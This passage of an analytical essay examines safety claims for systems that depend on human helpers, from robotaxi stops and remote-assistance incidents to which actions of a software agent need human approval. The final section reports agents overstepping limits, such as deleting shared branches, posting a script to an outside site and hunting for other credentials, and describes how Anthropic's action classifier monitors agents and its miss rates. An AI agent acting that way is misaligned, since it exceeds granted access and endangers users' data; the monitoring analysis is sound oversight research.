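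For road vehicles, the standard SAE J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. This is weaker than a safe state. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that it is only the least risky state available at the time, and may still be too risky to accept. A car that breaks down in a motorway lane may be in its minimal risk condition. A remote operator then has to choose between leaving it there and driving it slowly to the hard shoulder, knowing that the connection might drop or the damaged car might swerve into another lane on the way. Both choices may be unacceptable. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the concept, so that some stops would not qualify.

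Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should not drive where its emergency manoeuvre would end somewhere unacceptable, even if it can otherwise drive there well. The designer makes the formal claim's premise true by removing those places from *S*, but this could rule out tunnels, narrow bridges and many motorways without a hard shoulder.

A stop can also be safe for the car but harmful to others. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, around 10 robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024, several vehicles in Austin pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a vehicle in Austin reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. These are incident reports, some of them from hearings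 and news stories, so they can't show how common the problem is. But a designer who lists only collisions as hazardous outcomes will count every one of these stops as safe. Adding "does not block an emergency vehicle" to the requirements makes *S* smaller, and on a one-lane street it may exclude every place to stop.

### Noticing the danger

In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and Cruise eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Tandon and colleagues list a matching case in which a human driver had hit the pedestrian first.

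The safe action was simple in principle. The car should have stayed still because a person was underneath it. It moved anyway, so whatever its software had detected did not keep it stopped. Remote workers can't help if the car moves off without contacting them, just as good brakes can't help if nothing triggers them.

The formal claim hides this difficulty by assuming that the system knows the state *x*. In practice, its sensors only narrow the possibilities to a set of states, and the action has to be safe in all of them. If no sensor covers the underside of a car, the system can't rule out that somebody is underneath after a collision. Pulling over to the kerb, normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, would be unsafe if somebody were there, so the car should stay still until someone has looked. But on a motorway, staying still may get the occupants killed, so there may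 be no action that is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings.

Kröger and Brettin found gaps of this kind in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. They listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop and worked through five of them in the sessions. In most of the scenarios the car could reach its minimal risk condition. In some it would have broken traffic rules or kept driving outside the conditions it was designed for, so they asked whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously. Doing so would make a person one of the safeguards again.

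A different problem is that people may switch off a monitor that intervenes too readily. During the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In 1995, the engineers therefore had test pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The engineers then set Auto GCAS to act when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery would become impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This leaves little margin for error in the terrain map or the navigation system. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation fault should not be able to make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground, so separate checks have to watch for such faults.

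### Getting to safety without help

Remote help can take a vehicle somewhere that it can't leave safely on its own. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a construction site. The car's software isn't designed for the site, so it calls a remote operator, who guides the car in. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the software may not be able to stop it properly in conditions it wasn't built for.

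Backup networks help, but the company that runs the cars can't guarantee a connection, because it doesn't control the phone masts or how busy they are. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that a vehicle should operate, with or without remote help, only where it can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. A dedicated onboard system would do this, and it would only have to handle the construction site well enough to stop there, not to drive through it. A system that only has to stop is presumably easier to build and check, and Sha proposed a simple backup for the same reason.

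Braking in a straight line is often not good enough. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how fast the second driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. Another approach, from researchers whom Brettin and colleagues cite, is to keep a corridor clear in front of the vehicle so that it always has room to brake if the connection fails. This applies the formal claim literally, since the car only moves to positions from which it can still stop, but it doesn't address the risk of being hit from behind.

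### How long a stop stays safe

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped more or less as designed, then had to wait for human commands. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars waiting this way in intersections. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

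There is good evidence that simultaneous requests overloaded the remote staff. Waymo reported the backlog to its regulator and told city supervisors that its system had been overwhelmed, and it has no obvious reason to invent a weakness of its own. How much of the disruption the backlog caused is less clear. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. CBS News also reports that mobile connections failed and that cars lost contact with the company, though most pulled over and parked. More staff would not have helped a car without a connection. Before Waymo had explained what happened, Smith also raised the possibility that the cars had rejected the advice they received or that the company had managed its queue of requests badly.

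A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how suddenly an overload can begin. Suppose 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 30 requests a minute there is almost no wait. At 50, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait

300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes.

The backlog can't grow forever, since a waiting car doesn't send a second request. A company that had measured only ordinary days would have seen replies within seconds and no sign of trouble. The power cut made many cars need help at the same time, so their waits were not independent. As Smith points out, some of the stopped cars also blocked others, so a place where one car can stop safely may not be safe for a fleet.

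Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. With extra staff, it takes more requests to cause a backlog, but enough cars can still cause one. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo has instead updated its software so that cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars then need less help, but they rely more on the software to determine when it is safe to cross. A car that can clear the intersection and park without waiting for an answer avoids both problems. On the night, Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, but the company had to make that decision.

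A parked car can also become less safe over time. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry. Mayor Lurie then called for statewide standards for such vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

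These cases show a tension in the premise, because "until help comes" assumes that help does come. If a stop is safe for only two hours, somebody has to arrive within two hours, and their arrival is a safety-critical human action. The formal claim covers the case where no human ever responds, so it requires a stop that is safe indefinitely. A company that can't provide one should say how long its stops stay safe and show that its crews arrive sooner even on the worst day.

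Resuming after a stop usually requires a person too. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. Neither rule prevents an operator from wrongly confirming that a fault has cleared, so the monitor has to check the restart as strictly as any other command.

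### Checking an answer the system had to ask for

The car sends the worker a question because it can't tell whether a shape is a wall or steam. If the worker replies "steam, drive on" and the shape is a wall, the car, like the taxi in Austin, can't detect the mistake without the fact it requested. The monitor from the simplex design can't help either, because it predicts the result of a command, and that result depends on what the shape is.

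A system that is safe whatever people answer can therefore use a reply only to choose between actions that are safe whether the reply is true or false. For the car, braking is safe either way, but driving on at full speed is safe only if the worker is right. So the worker's answer can never permit the car to drive on, even though that is what the car was asking about. The same is true of the taxi's question about the school bus.

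Engineers have two good replies to this. One is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Sha's example is sorting a list. If a fast but unverified program, or a person, sorts 1,000 items, a checker needs only 999 comparisons between neighbours to confirm the order, while bubble sort, a simple method, may need 499,500 to produce it. Sha's design also prevents the sorter from adding, deleting or altering items, because otherwise an ordered list of the wrong items would pass. If the answer fails the check or comes too late, the system runs bubble sort itself, so the result is always correct, whoever does the sorting.

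A system can check some of the answers its human helpers give. A car that can't find a way around a row of cones may still be able to check that every metre of a worker's proposed path is clear. A coding agent has to trust the answer to "Is there a backup?", but if it asks "Where is the backup?" it can open the file and compare it with the original. Rewording a question so that the reply includes something to check takes little effort, and designers should try it before they look for more reliable people.

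The sorting example works because the checker has the whole list, so the person contributes effort or ingenuity but no information that the checker lacks. When a worker reports something that no sensor on the car can detect, the checker has nothing to compare the report with. A second worker who sees the same camera picture may not help much.

A check can also miss harm that lies further ahead. A worker may send a car down a clear street that ends in a flooded underpass with no room to turn. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most run-time filters focus on immediate dangers, such as collisions and leaving the road. It examines whether a high-level command keeps the rest of the mission possible, for instance by avoiding restricted areas and staying within the remaining budget. Hobbs and colleagues call the corresponding property *viability*,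 meaning that a permitted action must leave a safe action available later.

The other reply is that physical limits can hold whatever answer the human gives. Suppose a painkiller pump delivers 1 mg when the patient presses a button, then does not respond to the button for 10 minutes. However often the patient presses it, they get at most 6 mg in an hour. A car can similarly limit its speed. At 18 metres per second it needs 27 metres to brake, but at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, it needs about 19 centimetres. A correct answer from the worker still saves time. If the worker wrongly says that the grey shape is steam, the car can creep towards it and stop when its sensors detect something solid, so the mistake does little harm.

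Limiting how fast or how much a system can act fails when harm doesn't grow with speed or quantity. An agent that may delete only one file an hour can still delete the only copy of something valuable. Such a limit also fails when even the restricted action is wrong, such as creeping onto a railway crossing. A taxi that passes a school bus at walking pace whenever it is unsure whether to stop is less likely to kill a child, but may still break the law that requires it to stop. And a limit strict enough to keep the system safe whatever its human helpers answer may make it nearly useless.

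Refusing human input has drawbacks as well. Winther and Fredriksen warn that a monitor discards any output it can't accept, even when that output is better than the conventional controller's. The same applies to a worker's advice. If the car has misclassified a plastic bag as a rock, its monitor will reject the correct instruction to drive over it, and the car will stay in the road.

Both replies therefore fail for some questions, because the system can't verify the answer and no limit makes a wrong answer harmless. For these, the designer has to make the system work without the answer, add a sensor that can supply it, or accept that the human answer is safety-critical and measure how often it is wrong.

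### What maintenance and configuration do to the claim

Taken strictly, the claim that a system is safe "whatever people do" is false for practically any real machine. It covers everyone who ever touches the system, including the technician who fits the wrong brake pads and the engineer who disables the monitor. The pump's limit of 6 mg an hour protects a patient only if someone entered the right dose and loaded the right concentration of the drug. If a nurse loads a solution ten times too strong, the pump delivers 60 mg an hour while its software records 6, and the software cannot correct the error because it cannot detect it.

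Sha's own guarantee has conditions. The simple component must be out of reach of faults in the complex one, must run on time, and must work despite every fault in a stated list. A designer can make a similar claim for human helpers by limiting it to actions during operation:

if the listed conditions hold when operation begins, no human input during operation can take the system out of *S*.

The conditions might include working brakes, calibrated sensors, correct dose limits and an intact backup controller. People still have to ensure all this, so under the limited claim the system still depends on people, but some of that dependence comes earlier. This is often worthwhile, because earlier checks have advantages that a remote worker with a queue of waiting cars lacks. A technician can test brakes without having to finish in seconds, a colleague can repeat the test with separate equipment,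 and the machine can run some checks itself and not start if one fails.

The limited claim is easy to abuse, because a designer can label any inconvenient action "configuration". It is safer to treat a setting as part of operation if anybody can change it while the system runs. If a programmer turns off an agent's checks halfway through a task, that then counts as human input, and the claim holds only if the system stays safe with the checks off.

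Auto GCAS does not meet even the limited claim. Pilots can switch it off in flight, interrupt a recovery, or select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. Its designers deliberately allowed this because they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". The off switch also helped win pilots' trust. A version that pilots couldn't switch off would come closer to meeting the formal claim, but they would have no way to stop it if a fault made it steer towards the ground.

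## Whether remote helpers of driverless vehicles perform a safety function

Companies that run driverless vehicles say their vehicles stay safe even if a remote helper never answers, and most add that the software will refuse a dangerous answer. On this view, helpers keep trips moving and have no safety function. Critics point out that one helper's mistake sent a Waymo car through a red light, and another's sent a car past a school bus while children were boarding.

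### Assistance and driving

Both sides use definitions from SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compares these with rival definitions. In J3016, a person gives remote assistance only when the software meets a situation it can't manage, so that the trip can continue. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of the *dynamic driving task* in real time. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it.

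A helper who draws a path around a parked lorry is giving assistance, even if the car follows the path exactly, whereas one who steers the car along that path is driving. Other jobs are harder to classify, and Shi and colleagues describe a proposed third category, *remote intervention*, for a person who releases a stopped vehicle, orders a safe stop or switches the software off. They would themselves separate assistance from driving by how the vehicle's software processes the person's input. This distinction also helps a safety analyst, because it shows whether anything checks the input before the vehicle moves.

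AVSC-I-04-2023 is a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora, which led the work on its definitions, told Senator Markey that under this guidance helpers may give advice but cannot perform "safety-critical functions like the dynamic driving task". That wording makes it easy to assume that only a driver performs a safety-critical function, and so to overlook the risk of false answers from helpers.

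### What the companies claim

In their letters, the companies first claim that the software does the driving. Motional says its helpers can't steer, brake or accelerate, and that its software can't hand the driving over to them. Waymo adds that requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

The companies also say their software can refuse advice. May Mobility's software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Zoox says that if a helper is looking at an out-of-date picture, the car won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies promised their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Tesla doesn't say so outright in its letter. Tesla says that remote actions stay within a "carefully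 validated safety envelope", which limits speed and acceleration and requires a good connection.

Finally, the companies say that their vehicles stay safe if no remote helper responds. Aurora makes this a design requirement, regardless of why no one responds. Motional's cars are designed to make a controlled stop if the connection fails, and to stay stopped if helpers can't resolve a problem remotely.

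Tesla is the main exception to the first claim. Its helpers can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it, which is remote driving under J3016. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla also says its helpers play "a critical part in supporting vehicle safety".

Waymo acknowledges in its letter that its cars sometimes ask for help even when the software could confidently proceed, and calls this "a helpful safety redundancy". If the second opinion makes the car safer, the helper performs a safety function, and a safety case that relies on it needs evidence of how often the helper is right.

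### Koopman's case: can the decision cause harm?

Koopman has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that remote helpers perform a safety function if their decisions can harm road users, even if they have no steering wheel. This is too broad as a general criterion, but in his examples a mistake could easily be dangerous. A helper may have to read an unusual traffic signal, interpret the gestures of someone directing traffic, or decide whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light.

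Koopman's real case is from January 2024, when a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote helper gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported. He relies on a Forbes article that attributes the account to Waymo. The moped did not hit the car, so a system that only prevents collisions might not have protected the rider.

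In a later essay, Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, imagines a streetcar whose driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights. He changes the job a little at a time:

1. The driver sits on board, mistakes a red light for green, accelerates and causes a crash.
2. The driver does the same job over a video link.
3. "Stop" and "go" buttons replace the pedals.
4. Software handles most lights while the person watches and corrects it.
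5. When the software is unsure of a light's colour, it also stops and asks.
6. The software becomes so reliable that the person connects only when it asks.
7. The button press becomes one input to a machine-learning system, which almost always moves the streetcar when the person presses "go".
8. The company renames the person a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else.

Koopman finds no step at which the driver obviously stops being a driver. Such arguments can mislead, because small changes can add up to a large one. Step 6 changes the job because the person no longer has to watch. Before that step, the person can cause a crash by failing to notice that the streetcar is about to run a red light, whereas afterward the software has to detect that it needs help. But pressing "go" at a red light is just as dangerous at step 8 as at step 3. The companies therefore have a good argument about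 some errors of omission, but Koopman has the better argument about errors of commission.

### Smith's question: what does the vehicle do while it waits?

Smith classifies the vehicle by what it does while waiting for a remote helper's answer. Under J3016, a level 4 system must manage its own failures within the conditions it was designed for, while a level 3 system can call on a person to take over. If the vehicle keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would call it level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. With nobody inside to take over, such a vehicle would depend on its remote helpers for safety.

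This is a test for errors of omission, and the same company's cars can pass it in one place and fail it in another. A car passes if it waits behind a stopped school bus, as a human driver should. The Waymo cars that waited for answers at San Francisco intersections where the traffic lights were out failed, at least if a human driver would have treated the intersections as four-way stops and moved on. To guard against such backlogs of requests, Zoox tracks how busy its helpers are and can put fewer robotaxis into service, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre.

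### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

While the taxi waited for an answer about the bus's signals, another car passed the bus on the taxi's side of the road. A helper in Novi, Michigan, then mistakenly answered "No", and the taxi passed the bus, followed by the car behind it. There was no crash. The NTSB published this preliminary account in March 2026. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so its conclusions may not appear until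 early 2027.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the helper an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines, but this one was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which should hardly matter when the car and the bus are both stopped. The NTSB has not said what the helper saw or why the helper answered "No".

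Other Waymo cars had passed school buses because of a software fault. Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars stopped for a bus but drove on while its signals were still on, because the software had classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A software release in August 2025 caused this by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and knew of 12 related citations.

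That explanation doesn't involve the helpers, so the earlier incidents are not evidence against them. But those incidents do make it harder to say what would have happened on 12 January if the helper hadn't answered. The taxi might have stayed where it was or moved off on its own, although Waymo had released its fix by then.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents under review happened after the update, so it may not have been enough. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

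NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents. If several followed a helper's wrong answer, the error in January was part of a pattern, but if the software usually started the vehicle moving without a helper's input, the incidents are better evidence about the software than about the helpers.

### Could the car have saved a child anyway?

Waymo's best defence is that a car can still brake after a remote helper gives it a wrong answer. Waymo says in the recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working fully while its cars passed school buses. If the car would almost certainly have stopped for any child who stepped out, the helper's answer could lead to a traffic violation but would be unlikely to lead to an injury, so the answer would not be safety-critical.

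A collision in Santa Monica, California, the same month makes this hard to accept. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a student got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her. No helper caused the collision, and a single case can't establish how often braking fails to prevent one. But it shows that even a working car may not stop in time for a child who appears at close range. Children near a school bus can appear in the same way, so a helper's answer about the bus's signals should count as safety-critical unless Waymo can show that its cars reliably avoid such children.

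The helper who afterwards directed the car to the kerb made the kind of decision that Koopman discusses. The student had already walked away from the road, but in the Cruise accident the pedestrian was trapped under the robotaxi. Koopman asks what people would think of a helper who had told the robotaxi to pull over with the pedestrian still under it. That helper could hardly claim that the advice was harmless.

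### The claims and the two kinds of error

Each company claim can be tested by supposing first that the helper doesn't answer and then that the helper answers wrongly.

| Claim or practice | If nobody answers | If the helper is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software does the driving | Does not show that the vehicle stays safe | Does not show that the vehicle detects the error |
| Helpers don't prevent collisions in real time | A late answer matters less | Gives no protection |
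| The vehicle stays safe without a reply | Protects people if the vehicle can wait or stop safely | Gives no protection |
| The software can refuse advice | Gives no protection | Protects against errors the software can detect |
| May Mobility's helpers approve unusual driving choices | The vehicle keeps to its pre-approved behaviour | The vehicle may do something outside its pre-approved behaviour |
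| Tesla's helpers can drive at up to 10 mph | The car has to stop safely if the helper stops responding | Low speed limits the damage but does not prevent it |

The claim about refusing advice is harder to assess than the others because a car can check a proposed path far more easily than an answer like the "No" in Austin. Waymo's letter is more specific than the senator's summary of it. Waymo writes that its cars are designed to refuse unsafe *path suggestions*, but it makes no equally specific promise about false answers to factual questions.

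If a May Mobility vehicle normally keeps to a set of pre-approved behaviours, a helper who approves an exception removes a restriction. The software still has to check the manoeuvre, but the restriction presumably exists because some manoeuvres outside that set are riskier.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that Tesla disclosed neither the average nor the worst delay in its remote driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. It can stop within a few metres at that speed, but it can still badly injure somebody beside or underneath it.

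### Which rates would settle the dispute

Even if the seven companies disclosed how often their helpers intervene, that figure alone wouldn't settle the dispute. The number of dangerous answers that vehicles act on is

*R* × *w* × (1 − *q*),

where *R* is the number of answers that helpers give to questions with a bearing on safety, *w* is the share of those answers that are dangerously wrong, and *q* is the share of the dangerously wrong answers that the software refuses.

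Waymo says in its letter that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. The other figures here are hypothetical. Suppose helpers answer one such question every 1,000 miles, or 4,000 a week, and 1% of the answers, or 40 a week, are dangerously wrong. If the software rejects 99% of those, the cars act on about 21 a year. If it rejects half, they act on about 1,040. Most of these answers would harm nobody, as in Austin, but the helpers matter 50 times as much for safety in the second case, with the same rate of requests.

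The request rate mainly measures how much the service relies on people. Markey's office treats it as evidence of how autonomous the vehicles are, while Waymo says the raw number isn't material to understanding how well its software performs. Waymo is partly right, because some requests only ask whether a car is empty or clean. But a low rate wouldn't show that helpers are unimportant, since a rare question may be about a child in the road.

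Staffing figures don't reveal the rate either. If each of the roughly 70 Waymo helpers on duty answered one question a minute around the clock, they would answer about 700,000 a week, or one for every six miles driven. They may answer only a small fraction of that. Motional discloses that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%. Without totals, nobody can tell whether Motional's cars need help less often or need it for other reasons.

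Companies should be able to estimate how often helpers give wrong answers. Waymo already assesses its helpers on correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies those who make mistakes. Tesla audits randomly chosen requests, and May Mobility searches a database of interactions for ones that helpers could have handled better. To be useful here, the figures would have to separate dangerous mistakes from those that only cause a delay.

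The rate at which software refuses wrong answers matters most to the dispute. If it is close to 100% for every kind of safety-related question, the companies are right for practical purposes. But an average can hide a failure on one kind of question. Suppose the software refuses all 900 dangerous paths that helpers propose but accepts all 100 of their false answers to factual questions. The overall refusal rate is 90%, yet the software gives no protection against the kind of mistake made in Austin. Companies would therefore have to report the rate separately for each kind of question.

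To assess Waymo's claim of "safety redundancy", a regulator would also need to know how often a helper's correct answer stops a car from doing something dangerous. Helpers could turn out to prevent more harm than they cause. They would then perform a safety function both because their mistakes can cause harm and because their correct answers prevent it.

The companies say these figures are commercially sensitive. May Mobility adds that companies don't measure them in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by their current figures, but a regulator could require common definitions and keep the detailed data confidential.

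### Rules on remote helpers

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no US federal standards for remote assistance, but Zoox says that an exemption it received from the federal regulator, NHTSA, expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Zoox also trains its helpers under a California rule, Article 3.7 § 227.38(f). According to Nuro, the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based helpers and adds them to the relevant permits.

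There are no agreed international terms for this work. An informal 2024 document before a United Nations road safety working party, cited by Shi and colleagues, uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance. BSI Flex 1887, a British standards document from the same year, uses "remote operation" for the whole field. Other researchers use "remote management" only for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. A company could therefore appear to comply with a rule on "remote management" that was meant to cover a different job.

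Koopman wants states to require that helpers hold a licence for the type of vehicle, have documented training and regular skill checks, and work in a specified jurisdiction. He also wants logs that identify who took part in each interaction. These rules would make it easier to trace and correct mistakes, but a licensed helper in the right jurisdiction could still misread a picture. None of the proposals directly tests whether the software would reject a false answer.

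Koopman's proposals on liability could have more effect. He says he isn't a lawyer, but he argues that negligence law applies to people, not products. If a company can say its software was driving and its helper only advised, an injured person may be left with a product liability claim, which is expensive and hard to win. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving by its software, including when the software accepts bad advice. The manufacturer would then have a financial reason to reduce helpers' wrong answers and build software that catches them, whatever job title it gives the helpers.

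## Which actions of a software agent should wait for a person

A software agent can usually wait for permission without endangering anyone, and a programmer can often restore a file it deletes. Its designers can therefore choose fairly freely which actions need a person's approval. Designers of driverless taxis mostly lack this choice, since nobody can reverse a collision. Agent designers have good reason to require approval for only a few actions, because people who see many routine prompts tend to stop reading them.

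### Sorting actions by their effects

Whether an action should wait for a person usually depends first on whether it can be undone. If a project is under version control, which stores every earlier version of its files, anyone can undo an agent's edit to the code. Other actions can be undone only for a while, or only slowly. A deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, and restoring a large database may take an afternoon.

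An action's *reach* is the range of people and systems it affects. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

Sensitive data need separate treatment because copying them can do harm without changing anything. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside website. Deleting the post later would not help if somebody had already read it.

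It also matters whether the user asked for the specific action. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

These four criteria miss actions that weaken other safeguards. Turning off a nightly backup is easy to reverse, affects one machine and exposes no data, but it can make the next mistaken deletion permanent. Anthropic's rules for its automated reviewer have a separate group for such actions, including disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions.

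### A deletion from a live database

Suppose a shop asks its agent to remove customers who closed their accounts more than seven years ago. The table breaks this task into steps and lists the designs that make approval unnecessary for catching errors.

| Step | Main danger | What can replace an approval | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the live records | The agent changes or exposes them | A read-only account with no route to outside websites | Whether the agent may see personal data |
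| Make a trial copy | Personal data end up in a new place | An isolated machine and invented names | Whether real data may be copied at all |
| Run the deletion on the copy | The script removes the wrong records | Isolation | Nothing |
| Back up the live database | The backup turns out to be unusable | Restoring it on a spare machine and comparing the data | Nothing |
| Delete the live records | The wrong customers disappear | Tested restoration, a delay and a limit on the number of records | Whether to accept an interruption to the service |
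| Destroy the old backups | The loss becomes permanent | Nothing | Whether the data should cease to exist |

Isolation removes the most approval prompts. The agent can run its script on the trial copy a hundred times without permission, because the worst result is a ruined copy. This holds only if the trial machine can't reach the live database. A settings file that contains the live password would be enough to break the isolation, and agents sometimes look for credentials. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent that failed to log in searched settings and files for other credentials.

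Limited permissions work whatever the agent intends, because the database rejects any command they don't allow. Engineers could give the agent an account that can hide at most 5,000 records a day and can't erase any. The agent then couldn't empty the database, but it could still hide the wrong 5,000 customers' records.

Hiding records also leaves time to correct a mistake, since a separate program might not erase them until 30 days later. But if the shop relies on an employee to notice the mistake, the delay adds a human step that safety depends on, and that step is most likely to fail because nobody does it. An automatic check that compares the hidden customers with recent payments, and cancels the erasure if anyone appears in both lists, would be better.

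Whether the live deletion needs an approval depends largely on the backup. Suppose the agent does 50 such jobs a year and removes the wrong records in one of every 200, or 0.25 times a year. If the shop has tested its backups and restoration fails one time in 50, it permanently loses records

0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 times a year.

An owner who tolerates 0.01 losses a year could accept that figure without relying on an approval to reduce it. If the backups are untested and fail one time in five, the figure is 0.05. An approval as weak as the testers' in Anthropic's experiment, which cut risk by a factor of 1.16, would lower it only to about 0.043. Testing the backups is a better use of the shop's time.

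The calculation assumes that the agent can't change or delete the backup. If one account can delete both the live data and the backup, a single mistaken command may destroy everything. Restoring the backup also can't recall an email that the shop has sent to the wrong customers, and it loses any orders placed since the backup was made unless engineers keep a separate record of them.

The agent must still wait for a person before destroying the old backups. Privacy law may require the data to disappear, so keeping the deletion reversible would defeat its purpose. By approving the deletion, the owner consents to it as well as checking for errors. The owner should approve it after the delay, when mistakes have had time to surface.

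### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, works in a setting called *auto mode*. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through a fixed order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows every Python command.
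2. Reading and most edits inside the project go ahead without review. Changes to certain protected files, including the agent's own settings, do not.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route.

Anthropic's engineering post describes two passes within the third step. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. Adding the second pass reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 such actions.

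The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might cause it to classify a dangerous command as harmless, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic found that including both made the classifier miss more actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest when it received only the commands, but then it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

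If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a classifier that doesn't see results can't tell whether the agent found the name or made it up. Claude Code supplies some facts separately. For example, it checks whether a project has unsaved changes before the classifier judges a command that could discard them. This check is a better source than the agent's own account.

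By default, the classifier blocks production migrations (a type of change to live databases), mass deletion of cloud storage, and commands that expose passwords. It also blocks the agent from deleting any resource that holds data, unless the agent created it in the session or the user named it. In the shop example, that rule would cover the live database but not a trial database the agent had just created. The classifier also blocks a forced deletion if it can't work out what the command would delete.

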